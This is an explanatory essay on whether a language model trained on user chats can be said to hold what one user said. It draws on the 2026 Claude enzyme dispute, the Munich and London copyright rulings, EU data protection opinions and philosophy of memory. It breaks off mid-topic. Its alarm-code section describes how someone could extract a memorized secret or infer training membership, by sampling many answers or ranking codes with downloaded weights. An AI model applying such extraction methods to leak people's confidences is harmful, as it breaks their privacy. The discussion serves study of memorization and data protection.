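# Can a trained model be said to possess what a single user told it?

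## How something said in a chat can end up in a model

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on models of this kind. A company trains such a model by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts a huge collection of text well. Most of that text comes from web pages, books and computer code, but a company may also train later models on conversations that people had with earlier ones. Someone who once told a chatbot something in confidence may wonder whether the new model possesses what they said. People disagree about the answer, partly because they disagree about how training works and partly because they disagree about what it would mean for a set of numbers to possess anything.

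### The enzyme dispute

The question became a public quarrel in the autumn of 2026. On September 23, Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual group of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says it did so "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for about 21 hours as agents, each carrying out a long task with no person steering it. They started from more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template, and wrote up 20 candidates for people to read. In the system Anthropic announced, whose function is still unknown, a long row of evenly spaced repeats lies near the enzyme's gene. This layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing.

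In a New York Times story that ran in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They hadn't published any of this work, but they had regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished findings with Claude as they worked. He was concerned that "this information was used to train future versions of the models."

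Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them.

Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding", but Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, also reported that Mestre could not demonstrate any use of his work. He thought it more plausible that human direction and prior knowledge had shaped the search more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. A week later, he explained to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *Claude'un "keşfettiği" buluş üzerinde yıllardır çalışan biyolog, "otonom keşif" tanımına şüpheyle yaklaşıyor* (2026), that Anthropic had given Claude a narrow biological problem and that experts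 had prepared the data in advance.

The overlap between the two findings does very little to show whether one drew on the other. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems." Mestre said that most of the genomic data he used came from public databases. Two groups closely studying the DNA around the same enzyme may well notice the same repeats independently. But outsiders have little means of checking a company's account of its training data.

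Anthropic's denial covers two ways a user's words might have contributed to the discovery. The model might have been trained on them, or a biologist at the company might have read them in the transcripts.

### From the chat window to the training set

Suppose a bakery owner asks a chatbot for help with a business plan and types, "I'm selling the bakery in March and the staff don't know."

Before the model processes the bakery sentence, software cuts it into about 14 tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a whole word and sometimes a fragment or a punctuation mark, and each has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The tokens go into the context window, which is all the text the model takes as input while it writes a reply. This includes the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any files the user has attached. The model computes a probability for every token in its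 vocabulary from this input. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the input and runs the computation again, until the reply is complete.

None of this changes the model. If the owner asks ten messages later when the sale is due, the chatbot can answer "March" because the software has fed the earlier messages back into the model. Another user talking to the same model at the same moment has a separate context window, which doesn't contain the owner's sentence. At this stage the owner can read the sentence, the model computes on it, and the company's servers handle it in readable form.

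A context window can also hold text that the user didn't type into the chat. Mestre told Anadolu Ajansı that extensions gave Claude access to parts of his research environment, including his team's Slack messages and the Google Drive folder with its projects. When a chatbot opens a connected document, the document's text enters the context window just as a typed sentence does. So a user may have "told" a chatbot far more than they remember saying.

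Many chatbots also have a saved-memory feature. The software writes a note, such as "User plans to sell a bakery in March; staff unaware", and stores it under the user's account. When the user opens a new chat weeks later, the software pastes the note into the context window. (Some products instead search old conversations and paste in whatever looks relevant.) The note sits in an ordinary database, where the user can usually find and delete it. The model's weights stay the same, even though it feels to the user as if the model has learned something. If a chatbot mentions something from an earlier chat, that is therefore not evidence that anyone trained a model on that chat.

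The provider then stores the conversation in its logs so that the user can scroll back through it, and may also keep it to trace faults or investigate abuse. Log entries are plain text, which automated filters can scan and employees with the right permissions can open. A court may order the company to hand them over, and an intruder may steal them. The model has no access to the logs unless someone builds a system that feeds them into a context window. Anthropic's statement about its molecular biology team concerns this stage. It rules out a human reader on that team, regardless of what happened in training.

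A company may add some logged conversations to a training set, depending on its terms and the user's settings. Both differ between labs and change over time. Engineers typically remove account details, run software that looks for names, phone numbers and similar information, and discard duplicates and poor-quality conversations. The result is a file separate from the log, which engineers can search and may show samples of to paid raters. If the user later deletes the chat, the copy in this file is not automatically deleted.

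Filters of this sort look for identifiers such as names, addresses and numbers. The bakery sentence has none, so it could pass through unchanged, although the staff would recognise it at once. A remark about unpublished science, such as repeats beside a viral gene, could also pass through because it contains nothing personal, and it may look like the sort of expert conversation that a lab wants its models to learn from.

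Mestre's proposals to Anadolu Ajansı address this stage. He asked for explicit consent instead of vague defaults, controls that let researchers audit which connected services an agent can reach, and a clear separation between the data a model processes in use and the data a company trains it on.

### Into the weights

Until training, the sentence exists as text in one file or another, and someone with access could find it by searching for "bakery".

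A trained model is made up of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The model converts the tokens in the context window into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the weights and combines the results over many layers, and then produces probabilities for the next token. Training starts with random weights, which give useless predictions, and adjusts them a little at a time to improve the predictions.

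A single training step goes like this. The software takes a batch of text from the training set and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Wherever the model gave the actual next token a low probability, it receives a penalty. For a text of n tokens the usual penalty, or loss, is

L = −(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token n)],

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The software then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the model gave "March" a probability of 4% after "I'm selling the bakery in". A step on that sentence alone would push the weights towards a figure a little above 4%.

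But a training step is almost never based on that sentence alone. In a large run, one batch may hold millions of tokens, and the software averages the adjustments computed from them before it changes any weights. In a batch of four million tokens, the bakery sentence makes up three or four of every million. Its influence is somewhat larger than that share, because text the model predicts badly changes the weights more than text it already predicts well. Later stages of training, where a company is more likely to use conversations, often use smaller batches too, so each chat has more influence. In every case, the sentence's effect is spread over a vast number of weights and mixed with the effects of everything else in the batch, and the next step changes the same weights again.

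In one pass over the data, the software processes every example in the training set once. Developers of large models often have so much data that they make only about one pass over much of it. A text can still come up many times if it has copies, as a famous speech or a standard software licence does. What a single user types in a single chat usually has no copies, which makes it a once-seen text, meaning a passage that occurs in a single training example and that the software processes once. A text's trace is any difference in the final weights that results from its being in the training data. Experiments are needed to determine how strong a trace one exposure leaves.

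No known method lets an engineer search a trained model's weights for a sentence the way one can search a log. Yet the weights reach far more people than the log did, because they produce the new model's replies to every user, while the context window served one conversation and the memory note one account. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download a copy. The new model is always a later one than the model the owner talked to, whose weights were fixed before the conversation began, which is why Mestre spoke of future versions.

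"Training on chats" can mean different things. In the process above, the model is trained to predict the text itself, so each step makes the user's own words more probable. Many companies that train on conversations calculate the penalty only on the chatbot's replies. The bakery sentence then serves as input. The step makes a certain answer more probable when such a sentence comes first, but does not directly train the model to produce the sentence.

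Training on ratings or rewards is more indirect still. The owner clicks a thumbs-up, and the company uses many such clicks to train a second model, a reward model, to predict which replies people will like. The chatbot's model then writes new replies to various prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. A thumbs-up carries very little information about the owner's bakery. But the conversation itself may have been used to train the reward model, and if a well-rated reply began by repeating the owner's plan ("Since your staff don't yet know about the March sale…"), training on that reply makes those words more likely too. A company that promises not to train on chats therefore needs to specify which of these processes the promise covers.

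### Does the model now have it?

Researchers have three terms for what may follow. Memorization means that the model gives a training text a higher probability than it would if it had not been trained on that text. This comparison is needed because there are only twelve months, so a model may produce "March" without having been trained on what the bakery owner said. Extraction means getting a memorized text out of a model by prompting it, within a realistic number of attempts. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It requires already having the text, whereas extraction can reveal a text to someone who has never seen it.

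These don't always occur together. A model might give the bakery sentence a slightly higher probability, with the increase too small for anyone to detect from outside and far too small for any prompt to bring the sentence out. If the sentence went through training once, as text, and the company has since deleted the log and the training file, does the model have what the owner said?

On the containment view, a model contains whatever someone can make it reproduce, so the answer turns on whether the sentence will come out.

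On the patterns view, a model holds statistical patterns and no record of anyone's words, the owner's included.

On the retrieval view, possession depends on who could get the sentence out, by what means and at what cost.

On the recipient view, only a person or organisation can receive information, and the owner should ask about the company instead of the model.

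## Two opposed views: the weights contain the words, or only patterns

The containment view and the patterns view have been argued most fully in copyright law. If a model's weights hold a copy of a song, then a company that stores or distributes the model is copying the song, even when nobody is prompting the model. If the weights hold only patterns, copying begins when the song appears in an answer. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled on this question a week apart and reached opposite conclusions.

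### The case that the words are in the weights

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The newspaper's lawyers had given OpenAI's GPT-4 the openings of Times articles, from a sentence to several paragraphs long, and the model had reproduced the text that followed almost exactly, for hundreds of words. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) compares one of these outputs, a passage about New York's taxi trade, with the original. The model left out the word "signature" before "yellow cabs", wrote "key initiatives" for "priorities" and dropped two sentences, but otherwise followed the article closely.

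OpenAI replied that prompting of this kind was misuse of its product. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the complaint by comparing the model to a toothpick. If you measure a toothpick from exactly the right point, convert the length into binary and translate that into English, you can find any message you like, including that day's lead article in the Times. Cowen was suggesting that the text comes from whoever does the prompting.

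But nobody can read a Times article off a toothpick without already knowing the article, because the instructions for where and how to measure would have to be about as long as the article itself. Any other toothpick would work just as well. A one-sentence prompt, however, doesn't include the hundreds of words that follow it, and a model that had never trained on the article would continue the sentence differently, so the missing information has to come from the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann similarly deny that a model is like a video recorder, which copies any programme equally well, because a model's training determines which texts it is better at producing.

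Cooper and Grimmelmann call a piece of training data memorized when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it. This test is stricter than the broader sense of memorization, which requires only a rise in probability. When a text meets the stricter test, they hold that the copying happened during training. An output that repeats the text is a result of that copying, and a filter that blocks such outputs does not change the weights.

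Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a newspaper article is a copy of it under US copyright law, whatever form the article takes inside the model. The law defines a copy as an object that holds a work "by any method now known or later developed", provided that people can perceive the work from it, with a machine's help if necessary. People similarly say that a photograph is in a JPEG file, even though the numbers in the file don't look like a photograph, because software can turn them back into the picture.

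Their argument doesn't extend to everything in the training set. They stress that much of what a model learns is general and comes from large amounts of data combined. Plaintiffs in some early US lawsuits claimed more broadly that a model is a derivative work of whatever its developer trained it on. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, report that courts generally rejected this claim. So anyone who says that a model contains a text has to show it for that text.

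### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the society that manages music rights for German composers and lyricists, tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o and found that it reproduced members' lyrics, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes. The nine songs at issue included Kristina Bach's recent hit "Atemlos", Reinhard Mey's much older "Über den Wolken" and Rolf Zuckowski's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei". The prompts were very simple, such as "reproduce the chorus of the song 'Atemlos'" (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

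According to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*, OpenAI defended itself by arguing that its models learn general patterns and don't store specific pieces of training data. It also argued that ChatGPT only strings together the most likely words, so the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA (case 42 O 14139/24). The judges compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's answers and concluded that texts so long and complex couldn't match by coincidence. They didn't need to know what was in OpenAI's training data. They reasoned that the lyrics must be in the model because a simple request produced the lyrics, and that the model was therefore a physical embodiment of them.

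It made no difference to the judges that the model holds the lyrics only as probability values. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", regardless of how a machine encodes a work. It also didn't matter that people can't read the lyrics directly from the weights, since they can perceive them indirectly through ChatGPT's interface.

The simplicity of the prompts counted against OpenAI. According to Meese, the judges accepted that responsibility may shift to a user who provokes an output. But the user in GEMA's example supplied only a title, unlike someone who pastes in most of a song and asks for the last line.

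EU law also lets companies copy works without a licence for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The judges held that this permission covers the copies a company makes while assembling training data, but not a copy that ends up inside the model. They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and in the model itself, so filtering the answers would satisfy only part of the order.

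The same court has since ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges again found memorization inside the model. They compared it to the JPEG and MP3 formats, which discard some detail to save space. By that reasoning, a model may still hold a copy of a song even if it gets a few words wrong.

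### The case that there are only patterns

In the London case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, complained that Stability AI had used its pictures without permission to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. By the trial Getty accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped its copyright claims about training and outputs. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* that the main copyright question left was whether Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy", namely the model.

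The High Court decided on 4 November 2025 that Stable Diffusion did not embody any infringing copies of Getty's works, as the law firm CMS summarises the finding. Training on the photographs had altered the model's weights, but the result was a set of learned patterns and features. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, notes that the court was willing to treat something intangible as an "article" under the statute, so Stability didn't win merely because a model is software.

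A strong point in favour of the patterns view is that a trace of a text is not a copy of it. If every trace counted as containing the text, a model would contain nearly every web page and chat in its training data, including the ones that no method could ever recover. Saying that the model contains the bakery owner's words would then mean only that it was trained on them.

The data protection authority in Hamburg applied similar reasoning to language models in a discussion paper of July 2024, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It argued that such a model stores no personal data at all. The weights capture only how tokens relate to one another, and a single token, such as "Mar" or "ing", gives away nothing about anyone. The authority concluded that people can't demand access to their data in the model itself or have it deleted from there. They can still make such demands about what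 goes into a chatbot and what comes out, and a company that trains on personal data must have a lawful basis for doing so. (The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a less categorical position that December.)

In a note in its 2025 report on VaultGemma, a language model trained with differential privacy, Google explains that it uses "memorization" to mean that a model can, in certain cases, generate text very close to what it trained on, not that the model "contains" its training data. Google thus accepts that models behave as Cooper and Grimmelmann describe, but does not share their view that this means a model contains the data.

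A model's weights can contain only patterns and still contain the words. The Hamburg authority's argument about tokens would apply equally to a diary, since no single letter of the alphabet reveals anything about anyone. A diary's information is in the order of its letters, and weights can fix the order of tokens. Suppose a model gives "March" a probability of 99.9% after "I'm selling the bakery in" and gives every other token in the sentence a probability nearly as high. The relationships between tokens then determine the whole sentence. Lemley and Cooper also describe weights as storing statistical relationships, and they explain memorization as the case in which those relationships are strong enough for the model to generate the work.

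Memorized text differs from other text by degree, and the difference can be enormous. Suppose a chorus has 50 tokens and the model gives each correct next token a probability of 99%. Its chance of getting the whole chorus right in one attempt is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 90% per token, the chance falls to about one in 200. At 50%, it is less than one in a quadrillion, although the model is still guessing each word far better than a person who has never heard the song. Most people would say that the model has the chorus in the first case and doesn't in the last. The one-in-200 case is harder, because the phrase "in the model" doesn't specify how high the chance must be.

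This also makes the two rulings less contradictory than The Decoder presents them. The Munich judges saw lyrics that ChatGPT had produced on request. In London, Getty had dropped its claim about outputs, and the copyright dispute no longer depended on whether Stable Diffusion could reproduce a particular photograph. One model may well have memorized nine songs while a different one hadn't memorized the photographs at issue. If the London ruling means that weights can never hold a copy because they consist of learned patterns, then the judges do disagree about the law, and the London ruling would be wrong about how models work.

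### The argument from size

Supporters of the patterns view often add a calculation. Take a model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, and training data of 15 trillion tokens, which are realistic figures for a small model. The weights come to 128 billion bits. Spread over the training data, that makes

128 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.0085 bits per token,

or less than one bit for every hundred tokens. Even an excellent compression program needs a few bits per token if it is to restore ordinary English exactly. A model fifty times larger, trained on the same data, would still have less than half a bit per token. So the model can't possibly hold all the text that went into it, or even most of it.

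The calculation is sound, and it rules out the idea that a model is an archive of its training files. But it gives only an average, and training doesn't divide a model's capacity evenly among texts. A model could hold one text in full and almost nothing of a thousand others with the same average.

The bakery sentence shows how little we can infer about one text from an average. Suppose storing its 14 or so tokens takes 60 bits, counting only what a good model couldn't have guessed from its general knowledge of English. Then 128 billion bits could hold about two billion such sentences. The training data would divide into roughly a trillion pieces of that length, so the model could in principle store one piece in 500 word for word. The true share must be far lower, because the same weights have to store grammar, facts and everything else the model uses, and training doesn't use their capacity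 perfectly. Still, any one sentence would easily fit, since 60 bits is a tiny part of 128 billion.

A text with thousands of copies in the training data has a much better chance of taking up some of the model's limited room than a text with one, because the software adjusts the weights in a text's favour each time it comes up. The argument from size is mildly reassuring for the bakery owner, since most texts seen only once can't be in the model word for word, and nothing obvious distinguishes the owner's sentence from the others. Learning more would require training models on texts that appear only once and measuring how much of them the models retain.

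### Where the cases stand

Neither judgment is final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* indicates that the company will contest the central question of whether memorization inside a model counts as reproduction. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when *KI-Urteil* (2026), on the music site laut.de, reported the ruling against Suno, also not final.

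In London, Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025 (Shepherd and Wedderburn, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, 2025). The judge who had ruled against Getty thought the appeal had "a real prospect of success" and described the issue as a pure question of law that no court had considered before (High Court transcript, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*). The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, 2026), and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

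A win for Getty on appeal might do little to support the containment view. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, reports Getty's current argument that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. The appeal judges could accept this reading of the statute and still agree with the High Court that the weights contain no photographs.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on whether a trained model holds copies. The Munich judges saw no need to ask it, because they expected it to clarify the law in a Hungarian case, Like Company v Google. Like Company runs several web portals and objects to how Google's chatbot Gemini uses its articles. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advises the Court on the case, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. He saw no evidence that Google had trained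 Gemini on Like Company's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

The questions he does want the Court to answer concern articles that Gemini fetches from the web while it composes a reply. Such an article is in the context window, whether or not it ever affected the weights. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also discusses training for completeness, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional. His opinion doesn't bind the Court, whose judges are now deliberating. If they follow his advice, they may leave the question from Munich unanswered.

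US courts haven't decided it either. Lemley and Cooper expect them to rule that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these lawsuits, though he had no clients when the two wrote the article. They call the likely outcome unsatisfying as policy. Under such a rule, whether a model contains a text would depend partly on how hard the text is to extract.

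### From a hit song to a confidence

Even if the appeal judges in both countries agreed with the Munich Regional Court, the bakery owner would still not know whether the new model has the sentence about the sale.

The nine songs are very unlike something one person typed once. People post the words of a hit on lyrics sites, in forums and under videos, with or without permission. OpenAI's models therefore very likely trained on "Atemlos" many times, whereas the owner's sentence probably has no copies. Meese does note that the lyrics weren't freely available online, at least not with the rights holders' consent, and the Munich judges reached their finding without knowing how often the songs occurred in OpenAI's data.

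The judges' method of proof wouldn't work for the sentence either. They could rule out coincidence because song lyrics are long and distinctive. If a chatbot wrote "I'm selling the bakery in March and the staff don't know", coincidence would be a plausible explanation, since the sentence is short and other bakers have sold their businesses in March. Only a comparison with similar sentences that were never in the training data could show whether training had made a difference. GEMA could also ask for lyrics by song title. A remark from someone else's private chat has no title, and a stranger may not know the remark exists.

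Another difference would remain even if the owner had typed the sentence a thousand times. Copyright protects how an author expresses something and leaves the facts free for others to use. The Court of Justice of the European Union reports Szpunar's view that a press publisher's right covers an article's form of expression, not the facts in it. Much therefore depends on whether a chatbot only states the facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

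Whether a secret is kept depends on the facts revealed, not the wording. If one of the staff learned from the new model that the shop would change hands in the spring, the owner's confidence would be broken, even if the answer repeated almost none of the owner's words. The model could also produce the owner's exact sentence for a stranger in another country without doing harm, if nothing connected it to a particular shop.

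Mestre's worry has the same form. A model could pass on an unpublished finding in any wording, or even without stating it, by looking in the right part of a DNA database first. If Anthropic had trained Claude on the Copenhagen team's chats, which it denies, searching Claude's outputs for the team's sentences would have been a poor test of whether Claude had learned the finding.

Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition requires a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a text. That suits copyright, but a model could fail to meet the definition and still reveal a secret. The view that weights contain only patterns doesn't help someone who has confided in a chatbot either, because a link between a particular bakery and a sale in March would itself be a pattern.

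## The view that possession depends on how easily something can be got out

Suppose the bakery owner also asks the chatbot to draft instructions for whoever locks up, and types in the shop's alarm code, 704918. A code makes a simpler test than a sentence about a sale, because a model can't reveal it in other words and knowing a lot about bakeries doesn't help anyone guess it.

### One code in a million

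There are a million six-digit codes. Assume that a model with no information about this one gives each of them the same chance. If someone asks it for the alarm code, it will print 704918 one time in a million by luck, so a single printout of the code proves nothing. What counts is how far training on the owner's chat has raised the chance:

bits gained = log₂(chance after training ÷ chance without it).

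Singling out one code among a million takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. The model gains 1 of those bits if training doubles its chance of producing the right code, and about 19 if training raises that chance from one in a million to one in two.

| Chance of printing the code | Bits gained | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 |
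| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 13.3 | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 18.9 | 2 |
| Certain | 19.9 | 1 |

It is hard to say where in this table the model starts to have the code. At 1 bit the chat has left a trace, but the trace is useless to a burglar, because getting the code from the model would take about half a million attempts on average, as many as trying every code in order. If the line were drawn at an even chance, which seems natural, a model that gave the code away on every third attempt would not have it. The retrieval view doesn't use a single line. On this view, possession depends on who wants the code, what they can do to get it and how much effort that takes.

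If a model prints the code one time in a thousand, a burglar trying its answers at a keypad that locks after three wrong entries will get in about 0.3% of the time. If the alarm also accepts codes over the internet without limit, the same burglar needs about a thousand attempts, which software can make in minutes. Someone with no alarm to test the codes on has to recognise the right one from the model's answers alone. This is also feasible, because after 10,000 answers 704918 will have come up about ten times and hardly any other number more than twice. If training had only doubled the chance of printing the code, this method would take tens of millions of answers.

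A person who has downloaded the weights can compute the probability of each of the million codes and sort them, without waiting for the model to print anything. Exposure, a measure researchers use for planted secrets, comes from this kind of ranking. Real models give higher probabilities to dates and patterns such as 123456, so thousands of codes would probably rank above 704918, although a gain of one bit would put it at the top if the other codes were equally likely. To see which codes had risen, the person would need a similar model that hadn't trained on the chat.

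The prompt may also supply some of the information. If someone types the first five digits, only 3.3 bits are missing, and any model will complete the code one time in ten. A fair test therefore gives the same prompt to a model that never trained on the chat, as careful extraction experiments do. A burglar also needs to know which shop the code belongs to, so the model must supply that link too, unless the burglar already knows it.

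### Traces, luck and cues

In *Remembering* (1966), C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argue that a person remembers an event only if experiencing it left a trace in them that later helps to produce their account of it. They imagine a man called Kent who sees a car accident in detail and later loses all memory of it through a blow to the head. A stage hypnotist who has never heard of Kent then makes a whole audience, including Kent, believe that they were in an accident, and by coincidence the details match the one he saw. Kent now describes that accident correctly, but he doesn't remember it, because his experience of it plays no part in producing the description.

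For the alarm code, we can calculate how much is due to luck. If training has doubled the chance that the model prints 704918, luck accounts for half of the times it does so. If training has raised the chance to one in a thousand, luck accounts for only one printout in a thousand. When the code appears, it then almost certainly comes from the trace, even though a burglar relying on the model would almost certainly fail in three tries at the keypad. Under the causal theory, memory therefore begins at a much lower probability in the table than usefulness to a burglar does.

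The retrieval view needs this causal condition, that the model can produce the code because it trained on the chat. If the owner had chosen 123456, many models would readily produce the code without training on the chat, and by ease of access alone they would count as possessing it.

Martin and Deutscher also deny that someone remembers an event if they forgot it and later heard the details again from a friend. Similarly, when a chatbot prints the code because software has pasted an old note into its context window, the information comes from the note rather than the weights. Martin and Deutscher also require the memory trace to match the structure of the experience. An accident might leave a witness so suggestible that they agree with any account of it, but this lasting effect wouldn't be a memory. Likewise, a model that answers yes to both "Is the code 704918?" and "Is the code 704919?"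 has retained nothing of the code.

Kourken Michaelian argues in *Mental Time Travel* (2016) that memory does not require a trace. He describes remembering as imagining the past with a reliable system, which may draw nothing from the event itself. This is plausible for remembering the cake at a childhood birthday party, since most parties have one. But no system can reliably reconstruct a random code without information that comes from the code, so both theories require a trace in that case. They could disagree about "March", which a model might well infer from when bakeries usually change hands.

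A trace may exist and still be hard to reach. In an experiment that the psychologists Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone described in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966), high-school students went once through a list of words sorted under headings such as types of animal. Students who were then given the headings as cues recalled more words than those who weren't, particularly when the list was long and each heading had few words under it. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words the unaided students missed were available in their memory but not accessible without the cue.

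By the same reasoning, a model that fails to answer "What is the bakery's alarm code?" may still have the code, because the exact words that came before the code in the owner's chat might bring it out. But a cue such as a heading also makes guessing easier. A student who reads "farm animals" may write "cow" without having seen the list. Researchers can use a random code and a comparison model to measure how much the cue alone contributes.

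Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) distinguishes beliefs a person already holds from beliefs they are merely ready to form. A person thinking about lunch still believes that Paris is in France, because the belief is stored and ready for use. The same person has probably never considered whether 61,204 is greater than 17. They would agree at once if asked, but they would be forming the belief then, not retrieving it. Similarly, a model that has learned how an alarm manufacturer derives its default codes from serial numbers could print 704918 when given the serial number of the owner's alarm, without any trace of the owner's chat. A stranger would get the same code from a model that had stored it from the chat, and the owner might not care about the difference, but only the
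second model has what the owner said.

In *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that listing the information a person has isn't enough to explain what the person does. One also has to specify what information is available for which purpose. Many people can't think of an English word ending in "mt" when asked for one, but immediately say yes when asked whether "dreamt" ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo would describe such a person with a table that pairs each task with the information available for it.

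Language models have shown a similar unevenness. Berglund and colleagues, in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When they asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models couldn't answer. Newer models may do better on this test, but the result shows that one failed question can't establish that the information is missing. A model might complete the owner's instructions with the right code but be unable to say which shop uses 704918.

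In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers require much easier access. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as someone with ordinary memory believes it before recalling it. They give four conditions: Otto regularly consults the notebook when it is relevant, he can get the information easily, he accepts it automatically, and it is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They were unsure whether the last condition is necessary.

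A saved-memory note about the alarm is fairly similar to Otto's notebook. The software pastes it into later chats, and the model normally uses it without question. Weights that yield the code one time in a thousand fail the condition about difficulty, so by this standard the model would need to be near the bottom of the table. But Clark and Chalmers were describing belief, which guides what someone does from day to day. A solicitor's office may possess a letter that has sat unread in its archive for thirty years. Something can therefore be possessed well before it is easy to get at, provided that somebody could find it with an effort they might actually make.

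### The test in European data protection law

European law applies a similar test to models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous information. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data never counts as personal data itself, as the Hamburg authority had argued for language models.

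The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) concluded that models trained on personal data aren't always anonymous. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects, which can differ from the original data and still retain its information. The EDPB left authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It made an exception for models designed to supply data about people in the training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, which it said can't be anonymous.

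For any other model, the likelihood that somebody extracts a person's data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that somebody obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. This applies to every person whose data went into training. When judging these likelihoods, an authority must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include who has access to the model, what other information they may hold, how much time and money they would need, and what technology is available at the time.

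The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". A one-in-two chance of the owner's name and shop coming out together with the code would obviously be too high, and a one-in-a-million chance presumably wouldn't be. An authority has to use its judgment for anything in between. It also has to decide whether to consider the chance per query or the chance across all the queries that a service with a billion users receives.

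Unlike copyright, this test covers a disclosure in any wording. The EDPB even includes inaccurate data that someone infers statistically from the model.

The EDPB notes that an authority may reach different conclusions about a model that anyone can download and one that only employees can use, since outsiders may try attacks the company never thought of. Filters on a chatbot's answers may make it harder to get personal data through queries, but they don't protect against someone who has the weights. The company has to document its case, and the EDPB suggests that its evidence may include the ratio between the amount of training data and the number of parameters. The argument from size is based on that ratio, so it can count as evidence even though it can't settle whether one sentence is in the model.

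If a company can show that its model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to operating the model as long as this involves no personal data, even if the company broke the law when training it. If an authority can't confirm that the company took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

### Personal for one holder and anonymous for another

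The next year, the Court of Justice of the EU, the bloc's highest court, ruled on whether the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms, without telling the commenters beforehand. Several complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court's press release on EDPS v SRB, sets out three findings from the ruling of 4 September.

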